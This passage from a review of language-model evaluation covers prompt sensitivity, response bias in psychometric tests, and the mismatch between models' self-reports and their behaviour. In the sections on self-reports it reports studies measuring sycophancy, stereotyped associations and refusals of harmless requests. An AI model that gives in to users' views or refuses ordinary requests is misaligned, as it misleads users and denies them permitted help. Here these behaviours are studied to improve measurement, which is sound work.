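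Newer models have the problem too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray characters, extra context or paraphrases to benchmark questions without changing the right answers. For each kind of change, the table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was on the worst altered version than on the original questions, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

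| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Even a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

An overall score can hide this sensitivity. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions, and under every wording a model gets the same six right and the same two wrong. It gets each of the other two right under half of the wordings, but always one or the other, so its score is 70% every time. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the right-or-wrong results into two parts:

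Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_prompt is each question's variance across wordings, averaged over all questions. Two of the ten questions are answered correctly half the time, which gives each a variance of 0.25, and the other eight have none, so V_prompt is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Wording therefore accounts for 24% of the variance, even though the overall score was the same for every wording. In the real data, this share reached about half for some models. Romanou and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits because they ran each question only once per wording, and some answers might have changed if they had repeated the same wording.

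Scores on short prompts without a right answer also vary with the wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the structural novelty of models' responses to a short open-ended prompt. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases. The model rankings still agreed more than chance would predict in most comparisons, so the test seems better at ranking models than at scoring each one.

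### Prompts that leave out the task

Part of the trouble is that short prompts often don't say what the model should do. A prompt for classifying film reviews, for example, might contain only the review and the word "Sentiment:". Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many sensitivity studies used prompts of this kind. They compared such prompts with fuller ones that state the task and list the permitted answers, using ten prompts of each kind, three tasks and six Llama models.

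They got the model's answer both by searching the reply for a permitted label, such as "positive", and by checking which label had the highest probability as the next token. The table shows the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B's mean accuracy (%) and standard deviation across the ten prompts.

| Task | Reply, minimal | Reply, instructions | Probabilities, minimal | Probabilities, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
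| Film reviews (2 labels) | 14.2 ± 15.4 | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 84.8 ± 4.0 | 93.1 ± 0.5 |
| Exam questions (4 labels) | 39.2 ± 16.5 | 52.4 ± 10.7 | 51.2 ± 20.7 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| News topics (4 labels) | 8.6 ± 4.2 | 68.0 ± 5.2 | 71.1 ± 5.0 | 70.4 ± 3.7 |

Accuracy on film reviews could fall to 14%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the replies to minimal prompts often contained no label. Instructions helped a lot in most of these comparisons. But when the researchers compared probabilities on news topics, the base version of the same model scored 63% with instructions and 70% without them.

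Minimal prompts also left the labels with very little probability. For the base model, the four news labels together had about 0.06% of the probability after a minimal prompt and 32% after instructions. Pecher and colleagues suspect that choosing between such tiny values is close to random. It wasn't entirely random here, since the model still classified 70% of the news items correctly and guessing would get 25%. But prompts that gave the labels more probability tended to produce higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 and 0.34 for the older Llama 2.

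The models seem to contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer. In the middle layers, these classifiers did well whichever kind of prompt the model had received. Most of the loss in performance appeared in the last layers, just before the output. Because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, their success shows that the information was present, but not that the model would have used it.

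Giving the model two solved examples per label fixed much of the problem. On the exam questions, the post-trained model's accuracy with minimal prompts rose from 51% to 67%, and the standard deviation fell from 20.7 points to 2.4. This fix can't be used for every short test. Adding instructions and examples to a near-empty prompt such as "Actually," would make it a different test. The lack of a stated task also lets different styles of near-empty prompt lead to different topics.

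### Paraphrases, punctuation and irrelevant text

Some changes to a prompt affect the answers to open questions much more than other changes do. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked four small post-trained models five survey questions, about the most important problem, a main news source, a top policy priority, an occupation and a city of residence. Each model answered each question 200 times at temperature 1 in three conditions: with a fixed wording, with small variations in spacing and punctuation, and with a random choice among ten paraphrases.

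Changing spacing and punctuation raised the entropy of the answers by 0.01 on average. Paraphrasing raised it by 0.98, which multiplies the effective number of equally likely answers by about 2.7. Paraphrasing had the largest effect where the fixed wording had produced the least variety. It clearly reduced variety in two of the twenty model-question pairs, where the answers already varied a lot.

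Qwen3-8B's answers about its city had an entropy of 0.38 with the fixed wording, equivalent to about one and a half equally likely cities, and 2.37 with paraphrases, equivalent to nearly eleven. If the model always gave the same city in response to a given paraphrase, but a different city for each of ten paraphrases, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. A researcher who used a single wording would see nearly the same answer 200 times and could easily take it for a settled preference.

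Romanou and colleagues found instead that typos did more harm than paraphrases for most models. The two results may be compatible. Rewording a factual question doesn't change its right answer, but a question about where a language model lives has no right answer to keep the replies consistent. Romanou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, and suggest it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

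Text unrelated to the question can also affect accuracy. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that raise a model's accuracy without mentioning the task. One model wrote 24 candidates, usually in the style of a persona, ritual or protocol, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The five best candidates became the basis for 24 new ones, and the process ran for three rounds. With the winning prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60% for the best of seven general-purpose methods, which include telling the model to think step by step. On the smallest model tested, the irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the "step by step" instruction.

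These prompts came from a deliberate search for high scores, so they show how far irrelevant text can move a score but are weak evidence of how far it usually does. They also transferred badly to other tasks. An OLMo model scored 90% on school arithmetic problems with the prompt found for those problems, but 14% with the prompt found for medical questions. Some of the gain may come from formatting. On a set of difficult science questions, prompts that were mostly gibberish worked about as well, as long as they kept a little English describing the format of the final answer.

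### Does the scatter come from the marking?

The scoring method can make a model seem sensitive to wording when its answer has not changed. Suppose the right answer to a question is "B: Paris", and a model replies "B" under one wording and "The capital is Paris" under another. A program that looks only for the letter will mark the second reply wrong.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve wordings each. When they scored school science questions with a standard method that compares the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when they instead used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each reply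 matched the right answer. For the four models that they could score both ways, the average correlation between rankings under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

As a check, for each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve wordings. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how answers are marked.

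That seems fair for the school science questions, where the figure was 86%. But it was only 52% on GPQA, the difficult science questions that Batorski and colleagues also used for their gibberish test, so nearly half of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once. The rankings of the four models on GPQA correlated only 0.50 even with the model as judge. Genuine sensitivity may occur mostly on questions where a model is unsure of the answer. If so, it will be common in tests of opinions and preferences, where there may be no definite answer.

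The argument does explain some of the other results. Pecher and colleagues' 14% for film reviews came from a program that searched for labels, and Romanou and colleagues told models to reply with the letter of an answer. In both cases, some of the lost accuracy may come from replies in the wrong form. The argument cannot explain Jang and colleagues' findings, because no answer to their survey questions counted as wrong.

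When a model judges the answers, the wording of its own prompt can also affect the results. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues, in reply to Hua and colleagues, that researchers need to measure how much sensitivity the judge adds. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judging prompt moved one model between first and fourth place in a comparison on factual questions, but the ranking on a dialogue benchmark never changed.

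Messing found that the judges were the main source of error in one safety test. Three judge models rated 141 replies as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate, and the judges' disagreements over particular replies added 16.7%. Rewording the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on average, but its effect varied between judges, which added another 12.4%.

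### Scores that stay steady for the wrong reason

A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. Psychologists include reversed items to detect it. In a test of neuroticism, agreeing with the forward item "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with the reversed item "I keep my cool" lowers it, so someone who agrees with every item gives contradictory answers.

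Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this in an equation. The response of model i to item j is

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the trait that the test is meant to measure, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is noise. The sign k_j is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one.

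On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a model with a trait of exactly 3 and a bias of +0.8 averages 3 + (3 − 3) + 0.8 = 3.8 on forward items and 3 − (3 − 3) + 0.8 = 3.8 on reversed items. A test with only forward items would therefore overestimate the trait as 3.8. A model with a real trait of 3.8 and no bias would also average 3.8 on forward items, but only 2.2 on reversed ones. A researcher can use the forward average F, the reversed average R and the midpoint m to estimate the trait as m + (F − R)/2 and the bias as (F + R)/2 − m. These formulas give a trait of 3 and a bias of 0.8 for the first model, and 3.8 and 0 for the second.

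Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 post-trained models, presenting each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. People who agreed more with the forward items for a trait tended to agree less with the reversed ones, and the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlation was positive, from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that gave high numbers on forward items also tended to give high numbers on items that meant the opposite.

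If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation. For neuroticism, that is 84% for the models (ρ = +0.68) and 9% for people (ρ = −0.82). Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models each gave the same number for all 300 items, but leaving them out would only lower the models' range to roughly 78% to 87%.

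The biases were also fairly large, which these percentages alone don't show. The percentages describe differences between models, so they could be high even for small biases if all the models had nearly the same traits. The proprietary models were the least biased, but even they had about twice the bias of the median person on two of the five traits, though they matched people on two others. Among the open models, larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlation with size was not statistically significant. A general eagerness to please doesn't explain the biases, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

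Bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 tests of risk preference, including gambling tasks in which the model chooses between two labelled options. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will look like a risk-taker. They measured how strongly the items within each of the resulting 29 tests correlated with one another. In tests with few or no reversed items, the average correlation was 0.61. Psychologists usually convert this into Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For ten items, alpha would be 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. In balanced tests, with about as many reversed items as forward ones, the average correlation fell to nearly zero.

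The more reversed items a test had, the less consistent the models' answers appeared, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 tests. For people, the correlation was −0.41. The models' result was similar when Meyer and colleagues showed earlier items in the conversation, read the answers from probabilities or flipped the scale. Leaving items with negations out of the personality inventory changed the forward–reverse correlations by at most 0.08, even though reversed items often contain negations and models handle negation unreliably.

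It is less clear whether items such as "I like to go to parties" suit language models. The statement has no obvious meaning for a computer program, and a respondent with nothing to report may answer out of habit. Meyer and colleagues accept that models may have stable dispositions that better tests could detect.

Format can also distort scores on questions with right answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 80% if "yes" is right for 80% of the questions. The paper therefore calculates accuracy separately for the questions where "yes" is right and those where "no" is right, and uses the lower figure, which gives such a model a score of zero.

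### Rules for varying the prompts

A test should use several wordings, because extra questions cannot make up for having only one. In a simplified form of Messing's formula, the error variance of an average score is

σ²_item / N + σ²_wording / V

for N items and V wordings. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 40 points between items and 6 points between wordings. With 1,000 items and one wording, the standard error is √(1.6 + 36), or 6.1 points. A researcher who ignores the wording will report 1.3. Raising the number of items to 10,000 lowers the true figure only to 6.0, but using ten wordings with the original 1,000 items lowers it to 2.3.

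The number of wordings needed depends on the test. On the school science questions, Hua and colleagues got similar results from twelve wordings and from over a hundred. The wordings must ask for the same thing in the same answer format, or the researcher will be averaging different tests. This is hard to guarantee for near-empty prompts, so it makes sense to report results for each style separately.

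Averaging over wordings can also make a result more accurate. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 100 survey respondents and compared the pooled answers with those of real people. With one fixed prompt, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When they varied the phrasing, the order of the options and the position of the respondent's description, the figure fell to 36%.

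About half of the items on a rating scale should be reversed, and researchers should report the average for forward items, the average for reversed items, and the combined score. Reversed items are easy to score wrongly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of models as survey respondents, which had not reversed the models' answers to 13 reversed items and used a measure of agreement bias that rose when a model followed the content of the questions. On that measure, GPT-5.4 mini's bias towards agreeing was 1.29. The corrected analysis uses a different measure, on which the bias is 0.21 standard deviations.

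In multiple-choice tests, researchers should shuffle the labels and positions of the options and count how often the model picks each label and position. Batorski and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B picked option A for 99.7% of the GPQA questions when given system prompts about being first, although the prompts never told it to choose the first option. In tests that use a rating scale, flipping the scale for every item is not enough to separate a model's response bias from the trait being measured. Meyer and colleagues suggest flipping it for half of the items, but they have not tested this.

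A report should say how much of the variance comes from items, wordings, judges and repeated runs. A small pilot that varies all four shows where extra effort would help. In Messing's safety test, using three wordings of the judges' instructions and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the basic design. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. On a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings, and wording accounted for just 2.7% of the variance, so adding questions was the first priority there. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the choice of prompt also accounted for little of the variance.

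A test that passes all these checks is reliable, but it may still predict nothing about behaviour in deployment, because each check compares the test only with another version of itself. Messing also separates reliability from validity, and leaves validity to outside evidence. Adding more wordings can make a test more reliable, which makes a real correlation with behaviour easier to see, but if the true correlation is zero, the observed one will stay near zero. An equally weighted average over ten paraphrases may also differ from an average over the wordings that users choose.

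Correcting for response bias could remove useful information about how a model behaves in real use. A habit of saying "yes" is an error in a test of extraversion, but people often ask chat assistants yes-or-no questions, and the same habit might affect those answers. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one type of test but less so between questionnaires and choice tasks. This suggests that the bias may not carry over to conversation, though nobody seems to have tested that.

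## Does what a model says about itself match what it does?

A self-report is a model's answers to questions about its own traits, values or behaviour. Between September 2025 and June 2026, at least five studies compared self-reports with behaviour. Four found little or no match, and the fifth found a partial match when the questions were about one specific behaviour.

### The case for questionnaires

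Psychologists have spent decades validating questionnaires on people. If those questionnaires worked as well on models, a developer could ask a few dozen questions instead of building a separate test for every kind of behaviour.

The best-known evidence in favour of models' self-reports comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. They gave personality inventories to eighteen models and collected more than half a million answers. According to Contreras's (2026) summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the scores of the largest post-trained models correlated about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. When Serapio-García and colleagues told a model to adopt a personality, the text it then wrote changed in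 the expected direction.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) describe two problems. First, reliability and validity were high for only eight of the eighteen models. Second, correlations need many respondents, so the researchers simulated them by adding random persona descriptions to the prompt. A high correlation may therefore show only that a model can play the same character in two tests.

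People's self-reports predict their behaviour imperfectly, so a perfect match shouldn't be expected from models either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites two benchmarks from research on people. Broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do something correlates about 0.47 with doing it. Squaring these correlations shows that traits rarely explain more than 4% of the variance in behaviour, while intentions explain about 22%.

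### Personality traits and laboratory tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested twelve post-trained models, from a Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered one questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals.

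The models also did four tasks adapted from experiments on people. In the card task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring rewards and others penalties. In the implicit association task, it pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups, which brings out stereotypes. In the honesty task, it answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states its confidence again on review. The last task measures sycophancy, the tendency to give in to other people's opinions. The model answers a moral dilemma, and the researchers then repeat the dilemma with a user's opposing view to see whether the model changes its answer.

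About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, more than the roughly 5% that chance would produce. But only 52% of the significant ones went in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A test doesn't have to follow the human pattern to be useful. If models that scored as more agreeable reliably resisted other people's opinions, the agreeableness score would still predict sycophancy. But the direction of the relationship varied between models and tasks, so nobody could know it in advance. Some of the largest models followed the human pattern more often (82% of cases for Qwen 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance, and one such result among twelve models is weak evidence.

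The percentages for individual models come from comparing runs of the same model. Han and colleagues used three system prompts and three temperatures, with three runs of each combination, and checked whether runs with a higher trait score had different task results. Much of the variation between such runs may be noise, which would make a real link hard to detect. When Kocielnik and colleagues later repeated the Big Five questionnaire under identical settings, a model's openness scores in the two rounds had a correlation of just 0.01. Finding no link between runs of the same model leaves open whether the questionnaire can distinguish one model from another.

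### Prejudice and values in everyday requests

Jung and colleagues compared whole models with one another, which is closer to what a company choosing a model needs to know. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. One item on the sexism questionnaire is "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." They paired each questionnaire with a task that people might give a chat assistant.

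| Questionnaire | Request | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write a reference letter for a man or a woman | Difference in the use of stereotypically male and female words |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to a white or Black person moving to a US city | Difference in the neighbourhoods' income, employment and similar indicators |
| Morality | Give advice on a dilemma | Share of advice that upholds a value such as loyalty or respect for authority |

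The questionnaires looked sound when the researchers compared them with one another. As research on people had suggested, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (rank correlation 0.47). But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour in the sixteen models that could do the tasks. The correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive for moral values. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the sixteen.

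The sexism result calls for some caution because the list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Both "I recommend her" and "her work" therefore add points, while "his work" does not, so letters about women score extra points because of grammar. This may inflate every model's score, and it could affect the ranking if some models use more pronouns than others.

The housing test doesn't have this flaw, and it shows large differences between models. The gap between the recommendations to white and Black users ranged from 0.01 for the smallest Gemma model to 3.21 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and it varied little between repeated runs. Within a family, larger models tended to have larger gaps but lower racism scores. Size may affect both. A very small model may have too little information about Chicago's neighbourhoods to steer anyone, and may also be worse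 at recognising which answer to a question about race sounds prejudiced. Even so, a company that picked the model with the lowest racism score would probably get one that steers its users more.

Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found evidence for a broader version of this idea. For each of eight open models, they compared the values and traits that came out strongest on standard questionnaires with those that came out strongest in replies to everyday queries.

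For the replies, Song and colleagues used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five ready-made answers. In earlier work, 681 people had completed questionnaires and rated how closely each answer matched their own thinking, which linked the answers to particular values and traits. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each answer, then scored the model on a value by averaging log P(answer | query) over the answers linked to that value.

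| | Two versions of the questionnaire | Questionnaire and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Five personality traits | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The figures are rank correlations, averaged over the eight models. The personality figure is very rough, because with only five traits to rank, swapping two can change the correlation a lot. It ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 across individual models. Longer answers have lower probabilities, but the gap between the two columns remained when the researchers corrected for length.

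The two methods may also measure different things. Song and colleagues checked this against the human data and found that people's questionnaire scores did predict which answers they identified with. However, the link between values and answers was fairly loose even for people. The value linked to an answer explained 8.4% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 2.3% if the labels were random. In the models' questionnaire answers, the value behind an item explained 53% of the variance. It was therefore unrealistic to expect a rank correlation as high as 0.74 from the replies.

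The models probably look so consistent on questionnaires because it is obvious what each item measures. For example, the word "forgiving" shows that an item is about agreeableness. The researchers asked seven of the models whether a given item measured a given value or trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the everyday queries and answers. A model can therefore recognise the topic of a questionnaire item and give the answer its training favours, without any general tendency to behave that way.

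Song and colleagues found support for this explanation when they made the wording of the items less obvious. For example, they changed "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variance that the traits explained then fell from 49% to 24% on the personality questionnaire. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. Agreement between the questionnaires and the replies improved a little, so obvious wording seems to be part of the problem.

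### Questions written for language models

Perhaps the tests fail because terms for human traits don't describe a computer program well. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about things chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each in a fresh conversation. A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the items into five traits. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, deference means staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness means refusing ambiguous requests. Boldness covers original and opinionated answers, and verbosity covers preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers of help.

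To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on the five traits, and none rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

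| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The mean correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The questionnaire had excellent internal consistency, at least 0.93 for all five traits. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

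Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and people's ratings. Those ratings have a reliability of 0.31, so by the attenuation formula even a perfect self-report would have an expected correlation with them of only √0.31, or about 0.56. The observed correlation is about 71% of that ceiling. For guardedness, the ceiling is √0.62, or about 0.79, but the observed correlation is −0.14, so noisy ratings can't explain why self-reported guardedness didn't match people's ratings.

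The evidence that verbosity is an exception is rather weak, though. With 25 models, the confidence interval for its correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The verbosity scale also has few reversed items, so it offers little protection against response bias. Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). It correlated slightly better with how often a model offered further help (0.35), which suggests that the questionnaire measures a tendency to add unrequested extras more than length.

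These scores are also hard to interpret because they depend on the type of item. In some of the 300 items, the model chose between four courses of action in a scenario instead of rating a statement. Both types were supposed to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. At least one type will therefore fail to predict behaviour.

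The test of behaviour is also limited because it uses only twenty prompts, with just four written for each trait. A model that refuses certain ambiguous requests will not seem guarded if none of the prompts resembles those requests.

### Why agreement with model judges can mislead

Researchers often use a model to label behaviour because human raters are slow and expensive. In Contreras, this choice would have changed the conclusion about responsiveness. Self-reports correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings, which most readers would take as good support for the questionnaire, but only 0.18 with people's ratings.

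The people and the judges agreed fairly well with each other (0.59), so the judges weren't simply wrong. They seem to share something with the self-reports that people's ratings lack. Suppose instead that a single property lay behind all three measurements, and that the self-report, the judges' ratings and the people's ratings correlated with it at a, b and c, none of them negative. The correlations between the pairs would then be

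self-report and judges = ab, judges and people = bc, self-report and people = ac

If a single shared property explained the results, ac would have to be at least as large as ab × bc, because b cannot exceed 1. In the real data, ab × bc is about 0.3 and ac is 0.18. With only 25 models, sampling error could explain this difference. A direct test of 0.53 against 0.18 gave p = 0.04, without correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

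Judges' ratings might agree with models' self-reports because the judges are also models, with similar post-training. Developers train models to sound like helpful assistants. Models describe themselves that way, and a judge may give high marks to replies that sound that way too. Nobody has tested this directly, but Contreras did rule out a few simpler explanations by showing that the link between self-reports and ratings did not weaken after adjusting for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks.

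The judges' bias is easier to see in their verbosity ratings, which correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges seem to have treated verbosity as little more than length.

Using several judges doesn't help if they share the same bias. The remedy is to have people rate some of the same replies. Jung and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4o to classify the moral advice and checked 100 of its labels by hand, and 88 matched the human labels.

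### Asking about one specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, argue that the earlier tests used the wrong questions. Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, so a weak result for models is unsurprising. They turned to the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict a particular action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the equivalent item here is about the intention to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game.

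The researchers tested eleven models on the same four tasks. For each task, they wrote questions about two contrasting policies, such as relying on one's own judgement and deferring to others when uncertain. Each model answered questions about one policy and then did the task, without being told to act consistently. The 27 combinations of settings and two policies gave about 54 runs per model and task. The researchers correlated each model's answers with how closely its behaviour followed the policy, then averaged over models. They did this both with the questions and the task in the same conversation and with them in separate conversations.

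| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding the implicit bias task, the average for a single conversation is 0.40, close to the human benchmark of 0.47. The Big Five traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same three tasks, even when the researchers chose the best trait for each task. So asking about the specific behaviour clearly helps.

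The figures for people and models are less comparable than they look. The human figure means that people with stronger intentions are more likely to act. The figure for models compares runs of one model, half of them about one policy and half about the other. On honesty and sycophancy, the results form a separate cluster for each policy, and the correlation comes mostly from the gap between the clusters. Only the card task shows a smooth trend within each policy. In a stricter analysis, the researchers paired runs with identical settings and tested whether a bigger difference in stated intention went with a bigger difference in behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card task but disappeared for sycophancy (−0.02).

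There is little evidence on whether a questionnaire can rank models by how they behave. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card task, as psychologists would expect. But with eleven models and eight combinations of trait and task, this result may be luck. Another of the eight combinations gave a statistically significant result that was the opposite of what they would expect.

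### Priming or a stable disposition

A model's answers about itself might match its behaviour for two reasons. The model may have a stable disposition, a tendency from training that affects both. Or the questionnaire may prime the model, meaning that earlier text in the conversation influences later responses. A model that has just endorsed independent judgement still has that endorsement in its context window when it responds to the dilemma. Presenting the questionnaire and the dilemma in separate conversations removes the priming but leaves any stable disposition in place.

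By this test, priming explains the match between the models' self-reported and actual sycophancy. The models gave in to the opposing opinion 0% of the time after questions about independent judgement, 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. They answered the questions in much the same way in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), so the change was mainly in their behaviour.

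Even a questionnaire unrelated to the task can have this effect. After the Big Five questions, the models gave in only 17% of the time, and they turned over an average of 13.2 cards in the card task instead of 8.9. A safety check that puts the questions and the task in one conversation could therefore make a model look much less sycophantic than it is. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations because a deployed model rarely has its own questionnaire answers in its context.

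Honesty is the best candidate for a stable disposition, because most of its correlation remained in separate conversations. But the average correlation of 0.53 depends heavily on three models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the other eight were at 0.15 or below. The averaging method gives extra weight to correlations near 1, so the average is far above the typical model's correlation. Across all four tasks together, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

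### The inverted result for implicit bias

On the implicit association task, when models stated a stronger intention, their behaviour followed the policy less closely. This relationship was strongest in the two Claude models, at −0.97 and −0.95. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. They think safety training has changed what models say about bias more than it has changed the underlying associations, and they don't think the good intentions cause the bias in models.

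A simpler explanation may account for most of the negative correlation. Suppose a model's responses are equally stereotyped in every run, with a bias of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the study scores behaviour by how well it follows the stated policy, this model scores 0.2 in the runs about unbiased judgement and 0.8 in the runs about quick, intuitive judgement. If it rates its intention to be unbiased at 6 out of 7 and its intention to be quick at 3, the higher intention is paired with the lower score, and the correlation is −1 even though the model's behaviour never changed.

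In the real data, too, the models' stated intentions differed greatly between the two policies, but their bias hardly did. When the researchers compared matched runs using the raw bias scores, the correlation between intention and behaviour was only 0.16, and across models the two were almost unrelated. The safest conclusion is that a model's stated intention to avoid bias has little to do with how biased it is. The data don't show that the models with the best intentions are the most biased.

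Nearly all the models showed strong stereotyped associations, regardless of how they answered questions about bias. This is still a serious problem for anyone who checks for bias by asking the model.

### Personas change the answers more than the behaviour

If a model's self-reports reflect a disposition, changing the disposition should change both its answers and its behaviour. Three of the studies tried this by giving models a persona, a description of a character to play.

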